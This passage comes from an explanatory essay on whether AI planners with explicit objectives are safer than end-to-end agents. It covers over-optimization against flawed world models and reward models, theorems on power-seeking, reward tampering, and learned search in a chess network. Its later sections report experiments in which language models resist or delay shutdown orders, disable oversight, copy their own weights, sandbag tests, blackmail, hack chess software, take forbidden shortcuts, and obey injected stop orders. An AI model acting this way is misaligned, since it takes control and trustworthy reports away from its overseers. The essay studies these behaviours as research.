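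So the important question is whether errors are concentrated in bad plans. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the point where more optimization starts making results worse. Predicting it would require knowing how the error is distributed, and nobody can write down the true goal to measure the error against. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimization. Their argument is strong for a goal like satisfying human preferences. But in a simulator with a clear test of success, researchers can find that point afterwards by carrying out the plans.

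### What happened when planners searched longer

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, November 2026) studied planners and world models that other researchers had released, focusing on the cross-entropy method, which the robot arm also used. Each round of this method draws new candidates close to the best-scoring ones from the round before, and the average at the end becomes the plan. In these experiments, the planner drew 300 sequences a round, kept 30, and ran for 30 rounds, for 9,000 candidates per search.

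In the Wall task, a simulated agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The search tries to minimize the distance between the predicted final state and the encoded picture of the goal. Tian and colleagues ran the search's plan in the simulator after each round, on 148 problems. The plans reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60 rounds, even though the predicted distance kept falling.

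The planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. In 61 of these failures, Tian and colleagues could compare the failing plan with one that had worked, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. The planner had followed its objective, discarding a working plan for one that the world model wrongly rated higher.

This happened because of a flaw in the released training data. The pictures show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The world model therefore predicted half the true change in position, and the search chose actions that were too large. The model's prediction error on test data had looked normal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a system is safe, because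 optimization favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. On Wall, 85% carried over at round 10 and 44% at round 20. By round 20, the planner's choices depended mostly on the model's mistakes. Early rounds remove obviously bad plans, which the model can recognize. Later rounds compare plans that all look good, so small errors determine which one the planner picks.

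Tian and colleagues found the same problem in 7 of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested. Some combinations used a different planner, MPPI, which averages the candidate plans and gives more weight to those that score better on the objective. In the 7 bad cases, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other 6, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none. The bad cases included both planners and all three world models, so changing the planner would not be enough to avoid the problem.

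The type of extra search also mattered. On Wall, drawing three times as many candidates per round raised success slightly, from 39% to 45%, but running twice as many rounds lowered it to 28%. This may be because more rounds let the planner refine an exploit it has already found, although the paper does not test this.

Most benchmarks don't show the problem because they let the agent plan again after acting. With the usual procedure on Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds and allows another attempt, the same planner solves 88% of problems. Replanning helps a simulated agent that can walk back and try again, but it would not help the owner of the warehouse robot if the first plan had already broken the glassware.

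### Why reading the plan would not have caught it

The obvious remedy is to recognize bad plans before carrying them out. Tian and colleagues tried several automatic scores for this and measured how often each one ranked a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would get 0.5.

| Score | Wall | Cube (moving a block with a robot arm) |
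|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unfamiliar predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Size of the largest action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the model's predictions, and they did little better than chance. The search had already selected plans whose predicted futures ended at the goal, so failing and successful plans had very similar predicted futures. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real picture would be.

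This weakens the proposal to check a planner's predicted states for catastrophes. Even a checker that read those states perfectly would have approved the plan, because they showed the agent at its goal. It could still catch harm that the world model predicts but the cost function omits, such as broken glass that the warehouse owner forgot to count. But a longer search tends to find more plans whose failure the model doesn't predict.

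The experiment is limited as evidence about checking. It used automatic scores instead of human judgments of the plans, and the worst outcome was an agent ending up on the wrong side of a wall. Still, a human reader would see the same mistaken forecast. To do better, the reader would need information from outside it, such as the planned actions or a second model that doesn't share the error.

### Repairing the planner

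Tian and colleagues trained a small network on real pictures to infer which actions led from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states of each candidate plan, and the planner adds a penalty when these don't match the actions in the plan. For example, it penalizes a plan that calls for large movements if the predicted states show small ones. The researchers call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

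The check compares only the sum of each group of five actions, because these world models predict one state for every five actions and many groups of five lead to the same place. Going left and then right, for example, ends where going right and then left does. A network that is given only the states before and after can't recover the individual actions, so penalizing errors in them would penalize good plans too. Scoring each action separately, as an earlier method had done, gave 64% on Wall, compared with 76% for the sum.

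| What the researchers did on Wall | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard search | 39% |
| Kept every action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stopped the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalized plans on which five world models disagreed | 61% |
| Added the round-trip check | 76% |
| Corrected the position labels and trained the world model further | 82% |

Penalizing disagreement resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent but takes less compute. It probably helped less because all five models had learned from the same faulty labels, so they could share a mistake without disagreeing. Stopping early helped for the reason the worked example suggests, but it also gave up any good plans a longer search might have found. The round-trip check didn't require retraining the world model and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the tasks where this was measured.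 In another case, with MPPI, it raised the success rate from 56% to 94%.

The check brought no significant gain in the combinations where the planner had rarely lost a solved problem, and in one of them success with the check fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend testing a planner first and repairing it only if necessary. The check can also become less effective as the search gets longer. With 60 rounds of search instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, though on Cube it held up. The penalty is part of what the planner minimizes, so a planner that searches long enough will presumably find plans that keep it low for the wrong reasons.

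Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one way this could happen in *ATM*. A world model receives the action as an input, so its predicted state may carry a trace of that action that real states don't have. A network could then recover the action perfectly from the prediction, even if the real environment would respond quite differently. They test for this by training one network to recover actions from real transitions and another to recover them from predicted ones, then trying each on the other kind. The round-trip check avoids the crudest version of this problem because its network learned from real pictures. Chen and colleagues also found that how well an action could be recovered from real transitions was a much better guide to planning success than the model's prediction error.

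Two recent papers propose other repairs. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies a similar consistency test to models that generate an action and an imagined future together, and scores each candidate by whether the two agree. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead trains the world model on comparisons between the action taken and alternatives, which brought the planning cost closer to what happened when the planner acted. Like correcting the labels on Wall, this addresses the source of the error, but it requires retraining the model.

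### Searching against a score and training against it

None of this shows that a planner is worse than an end-to-end agent, since developers also optimize end-to-end agents against flawed scores, but during training. The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which compares two ways of optimizing a language model's answers against the same reward models. With best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, so the score is used at run time. With reinforcement learning, the researchers adjust the language model to earn higher scores, and the finished model no longer needs the reward model.

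Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them and defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as the flawed scores. The researchers measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, which says how far its behaviour had moved. The gains in true quality fitted two different curves:

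$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the score helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly its flaws reduce that gain, and each method has its own values. Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-$n$ peaks at half the value of $d$ where the gain returns to zero, and reinforcement learning at about 37% of it. Gao and colleagues warn against concluding from the curves that reinforcement learning does damage more slowly. It changes a model's behaviour in many ways that don't affect the score, so it needs a much larger $d$ for the same improvement. With best-of-$n$, $d$ stays small, and going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises it only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

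It is fairer to compare the methods at the same score, and on that basis they looked similar. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between score and true quality, but reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-$n$ did. This is evidence against the idea that over-optimization is specific to searching at run time. The explicit objective does have a practical advantage, because someone who finds that $n$ is too large can lower it immediately, while a developer who has trained a model too far has to go back to an earlier version or train it again.

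Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the original model during reinforcement learning, and found that it worked much like stopping early. A more promising remedy is to collect fresh judgments as the model changes. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times and each stage covers a distance of $d/k$, then, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain becomes

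$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

The extra term is the gain from the fresh judgments. It grows slowly with $k$, and the formula must break down when the stages become very short.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these models also over-optimize, even though their training uses no explicit score, and that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fits them well.

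In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They proved, in a simplified model, that the gain in true quality can grow no faster than

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

up to a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons people supplied and $K$ is the divergence from the original model. Until $K$ reaches roughly $\log M$, more optimization pays. Beyond that, the data is the limit and further optimization mainly exploits errors in the score. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles $\log M$, so by this rule 500 times the data raises the best possible gain by only about 40%. Marklund and colleagues had similarly argued that a safe objective needs a minimum amount of information about what people want. Here the amount of information sets how hard it is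 worth optimizing.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best true quality followed the predicted curve closely, though for the smallest reward model an ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well. The same law held for best-of-$n$ and for a method that gives more weight to high-scoring answers, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. But they did not train any network with reinforcement learning in this study, and they leave that test to future work.

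On the planning side, there is a comparison that looks as if it settles the matter. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, kept a trained world model fixed and replaced the cross-entropy search with a small network that takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. On Cube the network succeeded 98.7% of the time and the search 67%. On Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, it was 99.7% against 70.3%. The network was also at least 100 times faster at choosing an action. (On a third task, pushing a block, the two were about level.)

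That is good evidence that a policy can beat a planner on familiar tasks. It provides little evidence about over-optimization, because the network learned by copying recorded actions rather than by trying to lower the cost, and therefore had no opportunity to learn to exploit it.

Nobody appears to have run the full matched experiment. In it, researchers would search against a flawed cost in a world model with larger and larger budgets, and train a policy in the same model to minimize the same cost. They would then carry out both sets of actions in the real environment and compare them at equal predicted cost. Gao's study comes closest, but it covers answers to questions, not sequences of actions with consequences. Developers of run-time search have also paid little attention to flawed objectives. Most of their algorithms, including tree search, assume that the reward they maximize is exact,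 as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out.

Trained agents without a separate objective component can also exploit a flawed test. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment that instructed reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a strong chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the game software to register a win. They thought in text before acting, which is a kind of search, but no cost function scored their options. Gao's curves don't cover this behaviour. Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that their predictions might fail for models that could.

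## Does an explicit objective lead to more pursuit of power and self-preservation?

Planning can go wrong even when the objective and the world model contain no errors, as with Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person to protect its delivery. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to count how many other objectives would reward similar behaviour. Other researchers have tested whether language models obey an order to stop.

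### Counting objectives

Suppose a warehouse robot can end the day in one of four states. It ends up off if it lets someone shut it down, or parked in the north, east or west bay if it stays on. Its objective depends only on the final state and ranks the four without ties. Being off comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings and one of the bays comes first in the other 18, so three quarters of the rankings give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown. With 99 bays, the share would be 99%.

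Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at a conference in 2021. Like Russell, they used Markov decision processes. Their agent follows the policy that maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the pattern it settles into matters, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. The theorem compares two sets of these patterns. Suppose that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that neither set shares any states with the agent's other options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards to the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

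An agent that has shut down can only stay off. If an agent that stays on could settle into two or more other states, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" is counted over the ways of reassigning rewards among states.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to stay averages 2/3, because it can pick the better one, and the robot with three bays averages 3/4. A robot that is switched off is stuck in one state, so it has less power. The definition doesn't include influence over people, so a robot that can choose where to park has more power than one that can't, even if it can't influence anyone.

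The theorem describes where an optimal agent ends up, not how it gets there, and it assumes the agent gives the distant future as much weight as the present. Turner and colleagues have a result for agents that care less about the future, but it requires an environment with unusually neat symmetries. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead can't gain from preventing a shutdown tomorrow, unless its critic has learned to expect higher costs after a shutdown. Designers choose how far ahead a planner looks, which gives them some control over the strength of the incentive.

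### The property that makes an agent correctable

Real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced that assumption with a weaker one. They considered any procedure that chooses outcomes according to some parameter, such as a cost function. They called it retargetable if rearranging the parameter can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that every setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ rearrangements that lead to staying on, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

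$$N_{\text{on}} \;\ge\; n \cdot N_{\text{off}}$$

where $N_{\text{on}}$ is the number that lead to staying on and $N_{\text{off}}$ the number that lead to shutdown. In the parking example, swapping the value of being off with the value of any bay changes the robot's choice. There are three bays, so $n = 3$ and the count is 18 to 6.

The procedure has to be competent enough to reach the other outcomes, but it doesn't have to be good at maximizing anything. One that always picked the lowest-ranked outcome would satisfy the condition too. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the need for competence with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must get past traps to leave the first room. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave, so no choice of reward could make it do so. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, and they argue that most rewards would lead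 it out of the room. In 2022 they thought that agents were harmless because, like DQN, they were too limited, and could not learn the actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

Supporters of explicit objectives like planners because a new goal reliably produces new behaviour, but the theorem depends on the same property. The robot arm, for example, changed tasks when someone gave it another photograph. The theorem would not apply to an arm that did the same thing whatever photograph it received, but nobody could correct that arm.

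The conflict is only partial, because the theorem requires a parameter that can move the agent from shutdown to something else. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" procedure, which makes the same choice whatever its parameter is. Engineers could try to build an agent that is flexible about its tasks and stubborn about accepting shutdown. A power switch that works independently of the planner partly achieves this, because no cost function can change what happens after someone presses it. But the cost function can affect whether anyone reaches the switch, for example if the robot blocks the aisle leading to it. Engineers would also have to make the robot stubborn in every situation where its choices affect access to the switch.

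Leaving out the explicit objective does not avoid the problem, because developers can also retarget an end-to-end agent by training it on a different reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a trained agent that faces a choice about shutdown for the first time. Many reward functions give the same rewards throughout the training data but different rewards in the new situation. For example, swapping the values of shutdown and of another state where the agent could stay doesn't change the rewards it received in training. Training therefore doesn't rule out the reward functions that favour staying on.

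That argument assumes that the trained network behaves as if it were pursuing some reward function. Turner and Tadepalli caution that it may not, because rewards adjust a network's parameters without necessarily becoming its goal. A planner does pursue its cost function, so the theorems apply to planners more directly than to trained networks.

### Nobody picks objectives at random

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we can infer very little about any particular agent from counting reward functions.

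Thorstad, a philosopher, describes someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways of rearranging those values among the four actions favour a crime, the same proportion as in the parking example. That doesn't mean this person came close to a life of crime, because people don't get their values by shuffling. Thorstad expects that intelligent agents with a reasonable capacity for learning values won't get theirs that way either, even with imperfect training.

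The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose the parking robot could be off in nine ways, each with a different coloured light. Then 9 of its 12 final states would be shutdowns, and three quarters of the rankings would favour shutdown. Thorstad sympathizes with the reply that a sensible agent would treat the nine states as the same, but points out that this abandons the counting method, because we could no longer use the number of states on each side to infer which side the agent prefers.

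This is a strong objection to treating the 75% as a probability. It does not affect Russell's argument, which involved no counting. A robot with a delivery to finish has an obvious reason to avoid shutdown, regardless of how a robot with a random objective would behave.

Thorstad's analogy with moral learning also fits a language model better than a planner with a written formula. A program that minimizes minutes and breakages learns nothing about old ladies. Thorstad says it is easy to see how objectives could go badly wrong if people had to hard-code them, and argues that language models avoid this because they understand what people mean. For example, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.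 (That shows what the model will say in a chat, which is weaker evidence about what an agent would do.)

Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and seeking it by any means. Thorstad has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent might likewise value power without being willing to disempower humanity for it. A cost function can include such competing concerns, but only if people put them in.

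Gallow, also a philosopher, asked in *Instrumental Divergence* what would follow if an agent's desires really were random. Gallow found that a superintelligent agent of this kind would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that allow more choices later, and keeping its present desires. Gallow found no such bias toward acquiring resources or self-improvement. The three biases may also be very small. Gallow explained in an online comment that a bias means only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if it picked at random. With 1,000 options, that could mean a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

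*The Veto Variable* derives an incentive to avoid human override without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. The result gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't be used to predict how an agent will behave.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that they do. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so only one set of probabilities is possible. If it survived, it could usually bring about the same set by doing nothing, and other sets by acting. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than destruction.

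But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first option, which satisfies it with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't tell which option random agents tend to prefer without knowing more about their goals.

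The prediction becomes stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with practically any goal. If AI agents instead face many powerful rivals and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks the result may be of little use for predicting what they will do. Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals will be random.

Engineers can avoid much of this dispute when the objective is explicit. The theorems were designed to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals nobody knows, but engineers who have a planner's cost function and world model can simulate a shutdown and check which plan has the lowest cost. The simulation is better evidence than a count of objectives, although it covers only the situations the engineers think to simulate and repeats any mistakes in the world model.

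### Changing the objective

If people can change an agent's objective, a capable agent may be able to change it too, or to stop them from changing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines how an agent's incentive to do either depends on which objective it uses to score its plans.

Suppose the agent's current objective awards one point per rock and nothing for diamonds. It has ten steps and can gather one item per step. The short route leads past the user, who will change the objective after three steps so that only diamonds earn points. A detour avoids the user but leaves time for only eight rocks. The agent could also spend one step rewriting its objective to award a million points for each step it stands still.

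| How the agent scores a plan | Short route | Detour | Rewrite the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever objective is in place at each step | 10 | 8 | 9 million |
| By its present objective, expecting its behaviour to change with the objective | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| By its present objective, ignoring any change | 10 | 8 | 9 |

An agent that scores plans by its future objective will rewrite that objective to reward something easy, such as standing still. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could alter their own code. He proposed that they score predicted futures by their present reward function instead. Such an agent gains nothing from the rewrite, because standing still earns no points under its present objective. LeCun's planner also scores predicted states with its present cost function.

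However, an agent that scores plans by its present objective may have a reason to protect that objective. If it expects to gather diamonds after the user's edit, it counts only three rocks on the short route, so it takes the detour to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. This is a version of the preservation of desires that Gallow found. It defeats the purpose of an editable objective, because the user wanted diamonds.

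An agent that ignores the coming change takes the short route, meets the user and accepts the new objective. But it plans badly. It expects to gather ten rocks and gathers three, and it might spend its first three steps building a cart that is useful only for rocks. It also has no reason to protect its objective from a vandal, or to seek out the user if the route past them is longer. Carey's agents that received compensation for shutting down had a similar weakness.

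The robot arm's planning loop most resembles this third method. It scores each sequence of movements as though the arm will carry out all of it. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that a person changes the photograph halfway through, so the planner has no reason to prevent it. A critic could restore that reason, because it might learn from experience that states near the user lead to fewer rocks. Shutdown differs from an edit because a world model can predict that a robot's movements will have no effect once it is off. A planner could therefore be indifferent to edits and still avoid the off switch.

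### Language models with a goal in the prompt

Most experiments on self-preservation use language models and put the goal in the prompt. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave models a goal and in many cases told them to achieve it at all costs. Some models disabled oversight or tried to copy what they took to be their own parameters. A few did so when given a goal without that instruction. One model deliberately did badly on a test even without a goal in the prompt, apparently to remain helpful, an aim it had acquired in training.

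In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, some models placed in fictional companies resorted to blackmail or leaked information. A conflict between a model's stated goal and the company's plans was sometimes enough to produce this behaviour, but so was a threat to replace the model, even when it had no stated goal.

These scenarios put models under much more pressure than ordinary work does. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that some early shutdown tests found high rates of sabotage while models worked on simple maths tasks, but a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. It also describes a later study by Hopman and colleagues that found low rates of scheming in realistic settings. Those rates were highly sensitive to phrases in the prompt that encouraged a model to act on its own initiative.

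Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to preserve a machine-learning run that a cost-control system is about to terminate. The approved procedure is to export the run and request an extension, and the shortcut is to disable the control. They repeated each task under eight conditions, changing one thing at a time where possible, such as how much was at stake or whether anyone was watching.

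The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases out of 210. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The emphasis on the goal seems to have mattered less than whether the agent had a permitted way to reach it. Every condition included a task, though, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done without one.

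Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of shutdown itself. In *ShutdownMod*, they inserted orders to stop into recordings of agents at work. They gave seven models six kinds of order at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from the authorised operator. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% on real developers' sessions.

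These agents had ordinary tasks and no instruction to preserve themselves, but some put the task ahead of the order. In the developers' sessions, agents explained about a quarter of their refusals and delays by saying that the task took priority, and 61% of the refusals and delays came after the agent had confirmed the signature. One model, Kimi K3, treated a warning that its budget was nearly exhausted as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." The agents' stated reasons may differ from the real causes. On the software repairs, about half of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason.

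Biyani and colleagues also ran the command-line tasks without signatures. In a separate test, they hid unauthorised stop orders in files that the agents read while working. The right response was to carry on with the task.

| Model | Ignored or delayed a genuine order, with signatures | The same, without signatures | Obeyed a hidden, unauthorised order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
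| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Claude Fable 5 ignored or delayed nearly a quarter of the genuine orders, but it also resisted almost all the hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most orders of both kinds. An agent can therefore fail to stop because it is unsure who gave the order, as well as because it puts finishing the task first. Builders of a planner would face the same difficulty, because a rule that makes the robot stop on command has to specify who may give the command.

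### What prompts can show about planners

Writing "this is critical" in a prompt has no fixed effect, unlike raising $w$ in the warehouse's cost function. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) includes a test prompt that names climate action as the model's primary goal. The paper treats a prompt's tone as a nuisance variable, meaning that it may change the results but isn't what the test is meant to measure.

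The rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often a planner would resist shutdown. If a language model ignores one order in 100, people can expect it to ignore roughly the same proportion in similar situations. A planner that searches thoroughly makes the same calculation each time a situation arises, so it will either always try to prevent shutdown in that situation or never do so, depending on whether preventing it has the lowest predicted cost.

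The experiments show that an agent without a separate objective component can still put its task ahead of an order to stop. Removing the cost function would leave that conflict in place and make it harder to calculate in advance, because the agent's priorities would be spread through a trained network.

In the trials with a blocked procedure, several models broke a rule when they had no permitted way to finish. A planner with an explicit objective and a hard constraint against the shortcut would have stopped, provided its world model recognized the shortcut as a violation. If the objective only penalized the shortcut, the planner might have broken the rule too.

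## Does the explicit objective control the agent?

Engineers can predict a planner's behaviour from its cost function only if that function determines what the agent does. Training might have turned the policy, the world model or the critic into a mesa-optimizer with an objective of its own. Even without a hidden objective, these networks might determine most of the agent's actions before the search begins.

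### Why a planner might not need a second optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues describe when training is likely to produce a network that searches. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration, so 10 bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of 1,024. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits, and the agent will face $N$ situations that each call for completely different behaviour. If training prepares all the behaviour in advance, each situation gets $P/N$ bits. Training could also spend $f(x)$ bits on producing a network that does $x$ bits of search whenever it meets a situation. Each situation then gets those $x$ bits on top of its share of whatever training has left, so the best amount of search is

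$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

For example, let $P$ be 10,000 and let $f(x) = x^2$, so that stronger search is increasingly hard to learn. The best $x$ is then $N/2$ when there are at most 200 situations.

| Situations | Bits for each, with no learned search | Best amount of learned search | Bits for each, with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
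| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Learning to search adds almost nothing to the total if there are 10 situations and doubles it if there are 200. Training on tic-tac-toe, which a few rules cover, therefore puts little pressure on a model to learn search, while training on chess puts a lot. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and nobody has measured $f$ for a real network.

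They suggest that programmers could reduce the pressure to learn search by building search into the agent and leaving training to supply only the objective, which is roughly what a planner with a learned cost does. Suppose there are 100 situations and each needs 120 bits. Without search, training can supply only 100 bits for each, so the network has to learn at least 28 bits of search. If engineers build in 30 bits, the agent has 130 and doesn't need to learn any search. But if every extra bit earns a better score, there is still an incentive to learn search, and the best amount is still 50 bits, because adding a constant 30 to the formula doesn't move its maximum.

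Commenters on the forum post about LeCun's architecture disagreed along these lines. One reasoned that training finds search because search beats the alternatives, so an agent that already searches would face no pressure to develop a second optimizer. Another replied that the pressure comes from each module's own job, because a module can do its job better by optimizing something. Who is right probably depends on the module. The robot arm's world model only has to predict the next state, and searching for good plans wouldn't help with that. But a policy that has to name the best chess move in one pass would benefit from looking ahead, no matter how much search follows.

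Another advantage of building in the search is that designers can train the objective directly. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward when a lamp is lit, and the lamp always lights ten seconds after the agent presses a button. An end-to-end agent that had come to pursue button presses would behave exactly like one that pursued light, so training on behaviour alone couldn't separate them. But if a planner had a separate network for predicting reward, and that network predicted reward at the moment of the press, its prediction would be ten seconds early. Training would correct that error even though the agent was already pressing the button as often as it should.

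Direct training can't distinguish between objectives that fit the data equally well, though. In another of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. A network could predict the reward perfectly by detecting either doors or red things. If the agent later meets a blue door and a red box, its learned objective might favour either. This problem affects planners that learn to predict their reward, like that of Evers and colleagues, but people would at least know which network to retrain.

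### A chess network that looks ahead by itself

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, is a good test of whether explicit search makes learned search unnecessary. Programmers wrote the tree search that the engine uses to explore possible moves and replies. A network guides this search with a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and an estimate of who will win, which serves as the critic. Since the engine already looks ahead, the network might have needed only to evaluate positions well, without learning to search.

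In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Russell, switched off the search and examined the policy. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves in a single pass and that a weaker network gets wrong. Each puzzle has only one winning first move. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the solver's second. At each of its 15 layers, the network computes a list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares matter at which layer.

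The researchers first changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both boards and copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, its choice had depended on information held at that square. Replacing the tenth-layer numbers for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious part in the puzzle, the largest reduction averaged only 0.55.

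Jenner and colleagues then found how the information reaches the decision. Components called attention heads pass information between squares, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set the weight for that pair to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, and it did far more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

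Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of a larger one, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the move itself.

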